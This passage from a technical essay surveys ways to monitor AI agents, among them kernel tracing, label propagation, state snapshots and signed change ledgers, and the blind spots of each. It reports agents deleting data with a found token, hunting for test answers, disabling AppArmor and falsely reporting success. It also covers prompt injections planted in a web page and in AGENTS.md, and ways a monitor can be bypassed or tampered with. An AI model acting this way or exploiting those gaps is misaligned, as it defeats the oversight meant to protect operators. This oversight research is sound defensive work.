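1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

If all three base the choice on the trace ID, they keep the same traces and the chance rises to 1 in 100. This requires random trace IDs, and in 2023 W3C proposed a flag that marks an ID as random. A standard can therefore fix most of the inconsistency, but the company still discards 99 out of 100 traces and would keep one of the weekly revenue report about once every two years.

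Some tools wait until a request finishes and keep the trace only if the request was slow or failed. This works for the 41-second script but could miss an agent whose calls each take 200 milliseconds while they slow the database for everyone else. Most companies could probably afford to keep every trace that an agent starts, since agents make far fewer requests than a website's visitors. The agent's software can request this by setting the flag in the header to `01`. Other systems may ignore the flag, and W3C accepts that they sometimes should, because a hostile caller could otherwise run up a large tracing bill.

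An outside service may deliberately replace the trace ID on incoming requests to protect privacy or keep out forged values, which breaks the link to the agent's original request. W3C allows this but encourages services to do it sparingly. The outside company also decides whether customers can see the identifier in its logs. A standard could define a safe way to pass an identifier between organisations, but access to the records depends on contracts, and customers should agree on that access before an incident.

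The method is least useful when an agent goes outside the tools its developers prepared. The PocketOS agent sent its own request to Railway with a token it had found, and such a request includes a trace ID only if the agent adds one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had good reason to leave it out. Recording such actions requires a method that doesn't rely on the agent's software, such as tracing from the operating system.

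## Tracing agents from the operating system

The PocketOS agent could send its request to Railway without a trace ID, but not without using the operating system. Programs access the disk and the network card through the kernel, the core of the operating system. They make a system call for each operation, such as opening a file, connecting to an address or starting another program. An agent's software makes these calls, and so does every script it starts, however old. A monitor in the kernel can therefore record these operations even if the agent's software reports nothing.

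*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) ran Codex with three models on 77 tasks, three times each, and recorded system calls and network traffic. In 18% of the cases where all three runs passed the tests of the final result, the agent had also done things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it had read the files used to grade it. Much of this would not appear in an agent's log if a helper script did it.

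### Small programs inside the kernel

A common way to watch system calls on Linux is eBPF, which the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF Userspace API* describes as a way to extend the kernel "without changing kernel source code or loading kernel modules". An engineer writes a small program and attaches it to a hook, a point in the code such as the start of a system call. Whenever any program on the machine reaches that point, the kernel runs the eBPF program, which can record the time, process number and file name and pass them to an ordinary program for storage. The eBPF program can also keep data between events in tables called maps.

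A mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine, so the kernel checks each eBPF program before running it. According to the *eBPF Documentation*, a verifier examines every possible path through the program. It rejects any program that isn't certain to finish, stay within its permitted memory and meet limits on size and complexity. The kernel then translates the program into machine instructions, so it runs about as fast as the kernel's own code. The verifier doesn't check a program's purpose and would accept one that copies private messages, so Linux normally lets only privileged users load eBPF programs.

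Engineers can also place hooks outside the kernel. A kprobe attaches to a kernel function, while a uprobe attaches to a function in an ordinary program or a library it uses. With uprobes, an engineer can record data passing through an agent's software without editing that software.

For the shop's revenue report, kernel events would show the whole process tree, the script's use of the stored key and the connections to two addresses. But they wouldn't include the manager's request, and a busy machine produces many similar events unrelated to the agent.

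### Following an intrusion backwards

Security researchers were joining system calls into histories long before agents existed. Researchers at the University of Michigan built BackTracker in 2003, and *SLEUTH* (2018) names it as one of the first tools to trace intrusions this way. An administrator gives BackTracker a suspicious file, and it reads a log of system calls backwards. When it finds the process that wrote the file, it adds that process to a graph. It then looks for whatever could have influenced the process before the write, such as the program that started it or a file it had read, and continues from there. The timing rules out many links, because a program that read a file at 10:00 can't have used anything written to it at 10:05.

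BackTracker produced an early provenance graph. Its logging slowed a demanding workload by 9% and generated 1.2 gigabytes of data a day. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) also describes a forward search, which starts from one process and finds everything that could depend on it. A company would need the forward search to list everything an agent session affected, and the backward search to find out whether an agent was responsible for a strange file.

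The later system SLEUTH used the graphs to detect attacks as they happened instead of reconstructing them afterwards. Researchers working on "whole-system provenance" tried to make the graphs more complete by recording events from the moment a machine started until it shut down. They did so because, as *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) explains, a missing event can break the link to an important flow of information, and a wrong one can implicate a program that wasn't involved.

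Even in a complete graph, the edges show only possible influence. If a program reads 50 files and then writes one, the new file has 50 possible sources, even if the program copied it from a single file. Each source has sources of its own, so the graph soon includes much of the machine. Researchers call this dependency explosion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *MINOS* that one computer can log terabytes a day, of which less than 0.001% relates to an attack. Their system uses language models to choose which edges to follow. Across 14 attack scenarios, it found 92% of the relevant material on average, but only 64% of what it returned was relevant.

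Ordinary provenance graphs are also too coarse for agents. An agent's software may handle dozens of requests in one process, so the graph shows the whole session as a single node. An engineer can use it to trace a file back to the agent, but not to the prompt and response that caused the agent to write the file.

### How AgentSight joins messages to actions

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to record the model's messages and the system's events together. Messages to and from a model normally travel over an encrypted connection, so a monitor on the network would capture only unreadable bytes. The agent's software handles encryption through a library such as OpenSSL. It passes readable text to `SSL_write`, which encrypts and sends it, and receives readable text from `SSL_read`. AgentSight places uprobes on both functions to copy each prompt just before encryption and each response just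 after decryption, then joins responses that arrive in fragments.

A second eBPF program follows each new process to build the process tree, and records which files the processes open, which addresses they connect to and which programs they start. It greatly reduces the amount of data by discarding, in the kernel, events from processes outside the agent's tree.

AgentSight then links responses to actions by checking whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100–500 milliseconds after a response, and whether text from the response, such as a filename or web address, appears in the system call. The table applies these checks to two events from the shop's report.

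| Signal | Shell starts the script at 9:02:10 | Database client connects at 9:02:14 |
|---|---|---|
| Process tree | Matches: the agent's software started the shell | Matches: the script started the client |
| Time window | Matches, if the response arrived just before | No match: four seconds is too long |
| Text | Matches: both contain `weekly_revenue.py` | No match: the response never gave the database's address |

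Attributing the database connection therefore depends entirely on the process tree. The tree is good evidence here because it leads back through the script to a shell that matches on all three signals. Attribution would be harder if two sub-agents shared one process and ran the same command within half a second of each other, because all three signals would then fit both.

Zheng and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". Closeness in time is weak evidence, and a search for matching text can fail if the text changes between the model's request and the command that runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls by coding agents on Windows and identified 11,982 whose wording exposed them to such changes, though many of these may have run exactly as written.

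Finally, AgentSight puts the linked events into a prompt that instructs a second language model to act as a security analyst. This model returns a written explanation and a confidence score.

AgentSight's three case studies vary widely in how convincing they are. In the most convincing one, an agent had to download and build a C program. The project's README directed the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to read `/etc/passwd`, which lists a machine's user accounts, and send the file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, from the visit to the web page to the final upload, and merged them into 37. The second model classified the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task and gave a high attack score.

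In another case, a research agent running on GPT-4o-mini kept calling a search tool with the wrong arguments, reading the error and trying again. AgentSight identified the loop, but this is weak evidence for tracing from the kernel, because the agent's own log would also contain the repeated failed calls and a much simpler program could count them.

The last case involved six Claude Code sub-agents working on one software project. AgentSight recorded 3,153 events after merging and found agents waiting for one another and retrying when another agent had locked a file. Combining their system events was useful because each agent's log would show only its own delays. Zheng and colleagues suggest that clearer roles would have saved time and tokens, but they didn't rerun the team to test this.

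### Labels that stay with files

AgentSight discards events from outside the agent's process tree, so it would miss a scheduled job that runs after the agent has exited. Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe for this case. Like AgentSight, it uses uprobes to read model traffic, but it gives each new prompt a numbered label inside the kernel and passes that label to whatever the agent touches.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, give the basic rule for a similar system that tracks whether something has a connection to the agent. If an event passes influence from *u* to *v*, then

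marked(*v*) after = marked(*v*) before OR marked(*u*)

When a process writes a file, *u* is the process and *v* is the file. When a process reads a file, *u* is the file and *v* is the process. A marked process also marks any process it starts. AgentLoupe applies numbered labels in the same way, so an engineer can tell which exchange with the model a file came from.

Suppose the shop's manager asks for fresh figures every morning, and the agent sets up a nightly job. AgentLoupe gives her request label 17.

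| Time | Event | What gains label 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:05 | The agent's software sends the request to the model | The agent's software |
| Monday 9:06 | The agent starts a shell | The shell |
| Monday 9:06 | The shell writes `refresh.sh` and adds a line to the scheduler's file | Both files |
| Tuesday 2:00 | The scheduler opens its file | The scheduler |
| Tuesday 2:00 | The scheduler starts a new shell, which runs `refresh.sh` | The new shell |
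| Tuesday 2:00 | The script connects to the warehouse | The connection |

The connection on Tuesday can still be traced to the manager's request, even if the agent exited on Monday morning, because the label stays with the files. AgentLoupe attaches the label to a file's inode, the kernel's internal record of the file, instead of its name. Agent-Warden does the same, and a label stayed attached when a script renamed the file.

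Bao and colleagues staged two attacks to test AgentLoupe. In the first, an agent installed a scheduled job that opened a remote-control connection for an attacker. AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries and traced the later network activity to the model exchange that had produced the script. In the second, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read. A later session read the file and, when its user made an ordinary request, ran the attacker's command, which harmlessly printed "hacked". AgentLoupe used 126 log entries to link the two sessions through the file.

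The AGENTS.md case is also useful for ordinary monitoring. Agents often leave notes, scripts and settings for later sessions, and a mistake in one of these files can cause trouble weeks later, even without an attacker.

### Keeping labels from spreading everywhere

Labels can spread as quickly as edges in a provenance graph. Suppose each labelled process writes three files, and three new processes open each file. The number of labelled processes then grows ninefold at every round:

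9⁴ = 6,561 after four rounds

By that point a label says very little about what the agent did.

AgentLoupe's main defence is to give every independent prompt a new label. If a session opens a poisoned AGENTS.md, the session picks up the old label until the user's next prompt replaces it. AgentLoupe records a link between the two labels, so an investigator can follow the influence without treating both sessions as one event. Other rules stop an older label from replacing a newer one and keep labels from crossing between sessions. AgentLoupe also records the transfers it blocks.

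This works for agents because they send prompts, but the shop's scheduler never sends one. Once the scheduler has label 17, the basic rule would pass that label to every job the scheduler starts, including a database backup unrelated to the manager. AgentLoupe lets users exclude certain programs or make labels expire. But a label that expires after a day won't help trace a job that runs monthly, and excluding the scheduler could break the link AgentLoupe is meant to preserve.

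Small differences in the rules affect how many false links appear. AgentLoupe passes a label when a process opens a file, while Agent-Warden waits until the process has read some data. Agent-Warden is looser when a process ends, because it marks the parent even if the parent ignored its child's output. Cui and colleagues accept these extra links so that a short-lived helper program can't break the chain.

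Agent-Warden's file labels also disappear when the machine restarts or when the kernel clears its in-memory record of a file to free space. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in eBPF maps, which are also in memory, so a restart would probably erase them too. A label on Monday's script may therefore be gone by the time a job runs at the end of the month. Storing labels on disk would fix this but would be somewhat slower.

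### The cost in speed

Zheng and colleagues timed three tasks with and without AgentSight, running each three times. Bao and colleagues later timed similar tasks on their own machine, five runs each, with both AgentSight and AgentLoupe. The table shows how much longer the tasks took with monitoring.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
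| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling source code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The matching averages for AgentSight are reassuring, but the figures for single tasks are not reliable to within a percentage point or two, because an agent may take a different number of steps each time and the model's response time varies. With its labels turned off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster, which must be chance. Zheng and colleagues claim an overhead of under 3%, which is true of the average but not of two of their three tasks.

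Most of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from passing labels around. Compilation took 22.97 seconds with labels off and 24.78 seconds with them on, probably because compiling starts many processes and opens many files. The same work would be a smaller share of the total time on a task where the agent mostly waits for the model.

Cui and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.2–3.5% for Agent-Warden on bursts of process and file activity that didn't involve waiting for a model. This doesn't show that Agent-Warden's labels add less overhead than AgentLoupe's, because Agent-Warden doesn't capture model traffic and the two systems were tested on different machines. All these overheads seem low enough for ordinary use, but the timings don't include storage or the fees for the second model, which could matter more to a company that runs thousands of sessions a day.

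### How often the links are right

Neither AgentSight nor AgentLoupe comes with an error rate for its links. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe labels something wrongly or misses something it should label. They also didn't run AgentSight on their two attacks, but inferred from its design that it would fail. That inference is sound for the scheduled job.

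A proper test would need many sessions in which researchers already knew which response caused which action. It would also need plenty of unrelated activity on the same machine, because false links are most likely amid such activity. Case studies of staged attacks show that a system can find a chain when one exists, but they can't show how many false chains it would find during normal use.

Repeating a case doesn't solve this. Cui and colleagues ran one scripted sequence 30 times on each of two machines with each of two versions of Agent-Warden, and Agent-Warden reconstructed the expected chain all 120 times. The software is evidently consistent, but every run used the same sequence, which the researchers had designed to produce that chain.

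King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured a simpler link, between events and agent sessions. They gave each session its own container, an isolated environment with a separate process tree, and its own system-call recorder. In ten trials with three sessions running at once, none of the 8,240 events appeared in another session's log. This method shows which session an event came from, but not which instruction caused it. That would be enough for many companies, and a container for each session is much simpler than a labelling system. The method doesn't cover agents that run directly on a shared machine or inside a code editor, which is how many developers use them.

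King and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, also provide the best evidence that kernel records add something to an agent's transcript. They collected 4,047 sessions, some containing attacks, and trained or prompted ten detectors to identify the attacks. They scored each detector by how often it would rank a random attack above a random harmless session, so guessing would score 0.5. When a tampered tool secretly copied credentials into a log file, detectors averaged 0.59 using the transcript and other application records, and 0.98 using system calls. When the attack was misleading text planted in documents the agent retrieved, they averaged 0.91 using application records and 0.70 using system calls.

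Neither record can replace the other. Using both records gave the best result for all ten detectors when the attacks resembled those in the training data, and for seven of the ten when the type of attack was new. However, the sessions were experiments with deliberate attacks, and a detector that recognises stolen credentials may not help find an agent that overloads a database by accident.

The second model, which AgentSight and AgentLoupe use as an analyst, can also make errors. In AgentLoupe's scheduled-job case, it reported a threat level of 5 with a confidence of 0.95, but that confidence is the model's own estimate and doesn't mean that 95% of such reports are correct. Bühler and colleagues warn that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead a model that reads it, so an attacker could try to target the analyst as well as the agent. They use fixed rules instead, and their general rules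 caught four of five types of attack with no false alarms in 50 harmless runs. But the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, and fixed rules miss attacks that their writers didn't anticipate.

### Beyond one machine

An eBPF program records events only on the machine where it runs. When the shop's script queries a database on another server, AgentLoupe's label stays in the first machine's memory, so the second server receives an ordinary query under the `reporting` account. An engineer can install a monitor there too, but must then match the two machines' records by network address and time, or send an identifier with the request.

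Managed cloud services are a firmer limit, because the shop can't load an eBPF program onto the warehouse company's machines. The shop's own kernel would record a connection to the warehouse and a small reply, but not that the query read 0.4 TiB. Customers also can't trace an agent that runs entirely on a vendor's servers, because they have no access to the kernel.

At PocketOS, kernel tracing could have recorded the agent opening the file that held the token and then connecting to Railway. A uprobe on the encryption library used for that connection might have captured the deletion request itself. Neither would have shown whether Railway had deleted the backups, because the deletion took place on Railway's machines.

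Some activity on the agent's own machine can also go unrecorded. Cui and colleagues list two ways for programs to read and write files without the ordinary calls that Agent-Warden records, one of which is a Linux feature called io_uring. AgentSight and AgentLoupe can read model traffic only with uprobes on the encryption functions the agent uses, which some programs include in their own copy of an encryption library.

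Agent-Warden's design also assumes that the agent hasn't gained control of the kernel. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion gained administrator rights on several systems, and an agent with such rights on its own machine might be able to remove the monitor or change its records. Sending events to a separate machine as they occur would protect the records already sent, but the monitor would still miss anything that happened after it stopped.

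### The privacy cost of reading prompts

Encryption normally keeps messages between an agent's software and the model's provider private, but AgentSight and AgentLoupe make another, readable copy. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) points out that coding agents' messages contain private source code, credentials and unreleased features, so companies can't assume that collecting them in one place is acceptable. That criticism is aimed at tools that record prompts through the agent's software, and it applies more strongly to uprobes because they bypass the software's privacy settings. Claude Code, for example, leaves prompt text out of its exports by default, but a uprobe would still capture it.

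The agent's software resends the growing conversation with each request. If a command prints a password before the third of 40 requests, the password appears in up to 38 of them, and a monitor that stores every request saves a copy each time. Sending the record to a second model for analysis creates another copy, possibly at another company.

One way to reduce the risk is to do the analysis on the machine itself. For the Linux part of *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, the researchers ran their checking program on the developers' shared computer, with consent. Only the program's verdicts left the machine, and these disguised users and sessions and contained no command text. The drawback is that nobody can later tell from the verdicts what a command was.

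A company could also record only system events, as Agent-Warden does, and not the model's messages. This exposes much less, although a command can still contain a token, as a request typed into a shell often does. Without the messages, however, an engineer could find out that the agent wrote `refresh.sh` but not whether the manager had asked for it.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the full messages on the agent's machine for a few days, with tight limits on who can read them, and send only the labels and system events to the central monitoring system. An investigator who finds a suspicious label can then request the matching prompt. But if a scheduled job first causes trouble after a month, the messages will already have been deleted under most retention periods that a privacy team would accept.

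## Comparing the state of the infrastructure before and after

The shop can't install a kernel monitor on the warehouse company's machines, but an engineer can list the shop's tables there before an agent starts work and again after it finishes. If the second list contains a new table, something created it in between. This works even if the script dropped the trace ID, because the comparison only checks which tables exist.

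An engineer records the state of the infrastructure before and after the agent acts, then compares the two records. The engineer excludes changes the task required and changes that other people or programs made. Any remaining difference needs an explanation.

### The revenue report as a subtraction

Suppose the weekly revenue script fails one Monday, and the agent makes some repairs and runs it again. The shop recorded its state at 9:00 and 9:10. Each record is a set of items with a name and a value, so there are three kinds of difference:

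added = names in the second record but not the first

deleted = names in the first record but not the second

modified = names in both records, with different values

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses the same three differences to grade agents. Matching items by name or identifier prevents a modified item from looking like a deletion and an unrelated addition. A renamed table will still look like a deletion and an addition if the engineer matches tables by name.

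| Item | At 9:00 | At 9:10 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue spreadsheet | Absent | Present | The manager asked for it |
| Index on order dates | Absent | Present | None |
| Permissions of the `reporting` role | Read orders | Read every table | None |
| Warehouse table `tmp_revenue` | Absent | Present | None |
| Website version | 4.1 | 4.2 | An engineer published it |
| Number of orders | 18,204 | 18,231 | Shoppers placed 27 |

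The subtraction is then

unexplained = all changes − changes the task required − changes by others

= 6 − 1 − 2 = 3

The three unexplained changes are the index, the leftover table and the wider role. The index speeds up searches by date, but the database has to update it whenever someone places an order. The table will take up storage until someone deletes it. The wider role is the most serious, because it exposes data to everyone who uses the `reporting` account.

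The comparison shows only that these changes happened between 9:00 and 9:10, not that the agent made them. It also covers only what the engineer chose to record. If she had listed tables and files but not permissions, she would have missed the wider role.

### Deciding what the task required

Pysklo and colleagues let agents work on copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. They listed the expected changes for each of 224 tasks in advance, along with any fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other change counts as a side effect, and the agent fails the task even if it did everything the user wanted. Many earlier tests checked only for the intended result, so an agent could pass even if it had also deleted an unrelated file.

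The comparison also reveals work that an agent claims to have done but hasn't. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to gather files into a "hub" in Box, a file storage service. It used the wrong part of Box's interface, got empty responses and reported success. The state of the test system showed that the agent hadn't created the hub.

Writing down the expected changes is harder outside a test, because few managers would list the database changes they expect from a revenue report. It is more practical for recurring jobs. The shop could decide once that a reporting job may add a file to the reports folder and change nothing else, then apply that rule every Monday.

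Unlike the shop, Pysklo and colleagues could also rule out changes made by anyone else during the test, because each agent worked in its own isolated copy. They left notifications out of the comparison because they considered them irrelevant to their grading, but a company would care if an agent emailed every customer while updating a calendar.

### Inventories and drift

Cloud providers offer configuration inventories, which store each resource's settings and how they changed, so a company doesn't have to build its own snapshots from scratch. According to AWS's *Recording Frequency*, Amazon's inventory, AWS Config, can record each change as it happens, or save the latest state once a day if it differs from the previous record. AWS charges by the number of records (AWS, 2023), and a virtual machine that changes five times in a day produces five records under continuous recording but at most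 one under daily recording. Customers can override the default frequency, as AWS's *RecordingMode* explains. It would be sensible to record permissions continuously even if everything else is recorded daily.

Another approach compares the live system with the state engineers intended. Many companies describe their infrastructure in files, and a tool such as Terraform creates or changes cloud resources to match. A difference between the files and the live system is called configuration drift. Drift usually comes from manual fixes, automatic scaling and emergency changes, but *RIVA* (2026) notes that it can also begin when a tool creates a resource. A bug may leave out a setting without producing an error, in which case an agent's log would record a success.

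The command `terraform plan` lists the changes that would bring the live system back into line with the files. If the shop's files limited the `reporting` role to reading orders, the plan would include removing the extra access. This works without a snapshot from 9:00, which is useful when nobody knew the agent was about to change anything. But it would probably miss the leftover table. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, point out that Terraform doesn't detect new resources that someone created outside Terraform.

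The paper's own system, NSync, looks for those resources in the cloud audit log. It uses a language model to work out what each change was for, then updates the Terraform files to match. In a test on 372 staged changes across five projects, NSync produced a correct update within three attempts in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for an ordinary Claude agent. NSync's success rate on a single attempt was 80%. It is designed for valid changes that engineers forgot to record in the Terraform files. If a company used it on an agent's mistakes without reviewing each update, those files would then define the wider `reporting` role as the intended one.

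An agent can also hide a change from drift detection without meaning to. If it edits the Terraform files and applies them, the files and the live system match, so there is no drift. The files' version history would still show the edit.

A large company may have more drift than anyone can review. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) sorts drift into four levels of severity according to the type of resource and the setting that changed. In a test on more than 150 Terraform projects on AWS, filtering by severity removed 73% of alerts and kept 94% of the security-relevant changes. At those rates, a company with 1,000 alerts, 50 of them relevant to security, would have 270 to read and would miss three of the 50. This is probably worthwhile if engineers would otherwise ignore all 1,000.

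### Conditions that must still hold

An invariant is a condition that must remain true whatever else changes. Instead of reviewing every difference, the shop could check that no order from before 9:00 has disappeared, that the checkout still responds and that the warehouse can still reach the orders database. These checks work while shoppers are placing orders, because a new order doesn't break any of the conditions.

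Checking invariants can also reveal a danger before an agent acts. PocketOS could have checked for a backup less than a day old, stored outside the production volume. Crane had to restore a three-month-old copy, so this check would probably have failed on the morning before the deletion.

However, an invariant covers only what someone thought to write down. A full comparison would show the leftover warehouse table, while the three conditions for the shop would all pass. A company could check a few invariants after every session and run the full comparison only for agents that can change permissions or delete data.

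### What agents left behind in InfraBench

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, used checks of this kind to grade agents on infrastructure repairs. The 12 tasks included restoring power to a server, recovering a damaged database and repairing a file server's disks. The researchers tested 18 configurations, each a combination of an agent program and a model, and gave each configuration three attempts at every task:

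18 × 12 × 3 = 648 attempts

Every attempt started from a freshly built system with the fault already in place. The agent had full administrator rights and usually 30 minutes to repair it. Programs then checked the system, and in some tasks they restarted parts of it to see whether the repair lasted.

| What the checks tested | Checks passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Function: the service works and its data is consistent | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
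| Durability: the repair survives a restart or a fresh application of the settings | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup: no old settings, installation leftovers or open incident markers remain | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The best configuration, Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had a mean score of 89.2% but a perfect score in only 28 of its 36 attempts. The lowest mean was 45.5%.

The 38.9% cleanup rate comes from only two tasks. One involved the job scheduler Slurm and had eight cleanup checks per attempt. Agents passed 188 of the 432 checks. The other involved Pelican, a system for sharing scientific data, and had one cleanup check per attempt, which agents passed once in 54 attempts. If both tasks counted equally, the rate would be about 23%, so the exact number means little. Still, every configuration, including the strongest, left something behind in at least one attempt.

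The Pelican task came from a real incident at a university computing centre. Engineers had rebuilt a server, and its new identity didn't match the one in a central registry, so users couldn't get their data. Some agents saw that the server's status was "approved" and stopped without checking the key behind it. Others corrected the identity but made a neighbouring server unreachable. The strongest attempts usually passed 14 of the 15 checks. They restored the service but left a marker showing that the incident was still open.

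The marker is much less serious than the unreachable server, though it could lead someone to investigate a problem that no longer exists. The agents also couldn't see the checks. An agent working at the centre for the first time might not know to close the incident, as an experienced operator there would.

The durability failures are more worrying. In a network repair task, an agent could change the settings in use without saving them, so the connection would pass a test straight after the repair but fail at the next restart.

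### Why command logs and state checks disagree

Gao and colleagues also had a language model review the agents' commands for seven kinds of dangerous action. The model flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands. In 22 of these, the agents were looking for the tests or their answers. Three destroyed files or data, and two switched off the security feature AppArmor across a seven-machine system to get around a problem with an AppArmor rule.

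The state checks found hundreds of failures that matched no flagged command. Many were omissions, such as the Pelican marker, and an omission leaves no command to flag. Saving a setting in the wrong place also looks harmless in a log.

Dangerous commands can also lead to a good final state. Some agents deleted one machine's live copy of a database and let that machine rejoin the others. If the other machines have complete copies, the system recovers and the service passes a check. If one of them is missing data, the agent may have deleted the last good copy. The command was reckless in both cases, but the final state looks bad only in the second.

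The 27 flags amount to 0.16% of commands, but this isn't the rate at which agents cause incidents. Gao and colleagues had command logs for 515 of the 648 attempts, and for only one of the 36 attempts in one configuration. They kept the positive findings without a complete record of the negative ones, so an unflagged command may be one that nobody reviewed. Most of the flags concern a test that wouldn't exist in a company, and 19 of the 22 searches for tests or answers came from a single task. Listing a folder and wiping a machine also count equally in the total.

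The pass rates are shares of checks, and one mistake can fail several checks, so they aren't incident rates either. Gao and colleagues created the faults deliberately, mostly in distributed systems, and the tasks don't include managed cloud services like the shop's warehouse. They also kept the scores of agents that had looked for the answers, including one that downloaded a published solution, so some of the database recovery scores may be too high.

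### A signed ledger of changes

Two snapshots show a system's state before and after, but not the order of events in between. He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, propose recording each change, as it occurs, in a ledger that programs can add to but not edit. They designed the ledger to give an AI agent a compact account of the system it is repairing, but the ledger could also help people monitor what agents do.

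The ledger has four types of record. A transition is a change from one state to another, such as a service going from "ready" to "degraded". An observation is a measurement, such as processor use. A relation records that one thing has started or stopped depending on another. A checkpoint is a full copy of the current state, so a reader doesn't have to replay the whole history.

For the shop, a transition record might look like this in plain words:

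`reporting` role | 9:04:12 | read orders → read every table | session 5b8e

The last field is an optional reference to the task behind the change. If it is filled in, an engineer could search the ledger for everything a session changed.

The ledger protects its records in several steps:

1. The program that observes a change numbers the record and puts it in a batch with others.
2. It computes a hash of the batch, a short value that changes if anyone alters the contents. The hash also covers the previous batch's hash, so altering an old record breaks the chain from that point on.
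3. It signs the batch with a private key.
4. A collector checks the signature, the numbering and the link to the previous batch before adding the new one.
5. The collector regularly sends the latest hash to separate storage, so that someone who deletes the end of the ledger can't pass off the shorter version as complete.

He and Yu built a prototype and ran it on 16 machines with a demo hotel booking site and online shop. They injected 120 faults and had language models diagnose them from different kinds of records. Ledger records averaged 18 bytes, compared with 512 for the same information in a common text format. With the fullest version of the system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 3,820 tokens per incident instead of 34,180. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, rose from 0.87 to 0.95. The four main models they tested all date from 2024, and newer ones may gain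 less because they handle long logs better.

He and Yu also altered stored records 500 times, by changing bits, removing entries or cutting off the end, and the prototype detected every attempt. This is expected, since it was built to resist these attacks. In a more interesting test, they asked models whether a healthy service had failed during an incident elsewhere. The models wrongly blamed the healthy service 26.7% of the time when they had ordinary records, but all 60 answers were correct when they had the ledger. In another 30 trials, He and Yu interrupted the network, and the prototype reported each time that its records were incomplete.

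None of these tests measured how well the ledger links a change to the agent that made it. The faults came from scripts, and the task reference is only as reliable as the program that fills it in.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true. He and Yu assume that the observing program and its key are secure, but an agent with administrator rights on that machine, like those in the Hugging Face intrusion, might be able to sign false records. A signature also can't show that the change was authorised, or that the ledger includes every change. If the warehouse doesn't send records to the ledger, the ledger would lack `tmp_revenue` even if it kept every record it received and all the signatures were valid.

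### Changes that disappear before the second snapshot

The long query at 9:02 may have delayed every shopper at the checkout, but it didn't change the orders database. Comparing states can't detect temporary load, so an engineer needs the query history and response times. The ledger can also hold measurements, but in one version of He and Yu's design, routine readings update a running summary that the program saves less often, so a 31-second spike could be lost.

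A before-and-after comparison also misses temporary changes to settings. If the agent widens the `reporting` role's permissions at 9:04 and restores them at 9:08, the two snapshots match, although for four minutes anyone using the account could have copied the refunds table. Daily recording in AWS Config would probably miss this too, since it saves only the latest state. Continuous recording or a cloud audit log should show both changes. Yang and colleagues warn that such logs contain many records of short-lived resources. These records are noise when reconciling files, but a security team might want to keep them.

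Intermediate states can also help explain the final state. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) recorded each transfer of information between an agent's prompt, its memory and the systems it acted on. In 120 runs with deliberate faults, these records were enough to identify the step responsible 98.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Shah and Kathrotia chose the kinds of faults their records were meant to capture, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

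### Several writers at once

The shop's comparison was easy because only two of the six changes came from other people. Suppose instead that engineers and automatic processes make 120 changes an hour. The expected number of unrelated changes then depends on the time between snapshots:

41 seconds: 120 × 41 / 3,600 ≈ 1.4 changes

24 hours: 120 × 24 = 2,880 changes

Taking the before and after snapshots close together leaves less time for other people or programs to change the infrastructure, but someone still has to identify any changes they make and exclude them from the comparison. Audit logs usually provide this information, but when several users or programs share an account, such as `reporting`, an entry under that account doesn't show which of them made the change.

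Changes are even harder to attribute when two writers modify the same item. If the agent gives `reporting` access to every table and an engineer then removes access to the payroll table, the second snapshot shows a role with access to every table except payroll, which neither change would have produced alone. Someone comparing the snapshots would need to know the order of the changes to separate them.

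Changes made by others also make it risky to undo an agent's work. *Planarian* (2026) argues that agent systems need to restore earlier states after mistakes, both on the local machine and in remote services, and keep those states consistent with the agent's context. If the shop restored its whole orders database to 9:00, it would remove the unwanted index but also lose the 27 orders that shoppers had placed since. Removing just the index is safer, and the list of differences shows what to remove.

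The agent may also need resetting. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which, after a rollback, the server running the model kept data from the abandoned attempt. The leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the attempt's text was no longer in the prompt.

### The cost of taking snapshots

Yang and colleagues note that a cloud has no central record of its complete state. A program has to query each service separately, and frequent scans of everything can exceed the provider's rate limits. If a company has 20,000 resources and can query 20 a second, one snapshot takes

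20,000 / 20 = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

The shop's script ran for 41 seconds, much less time than a 17-minute snapshot takes. A snapshot that slow also doesn't show the infrastructure at a single moment, because the first resources recorded may have changed by the time the program reaches the last.

Comparing data costs more than comparing settings. Counting rows is cheap but doesn't detect edits. Detecting every edit may require reading the whole table, and reading 2 terabytes in BigQuery costs about $11 at list price. Reading the table before and after each report would cost about $23, roughly nine times as much as the $2.50 query the comparison is meant to check.

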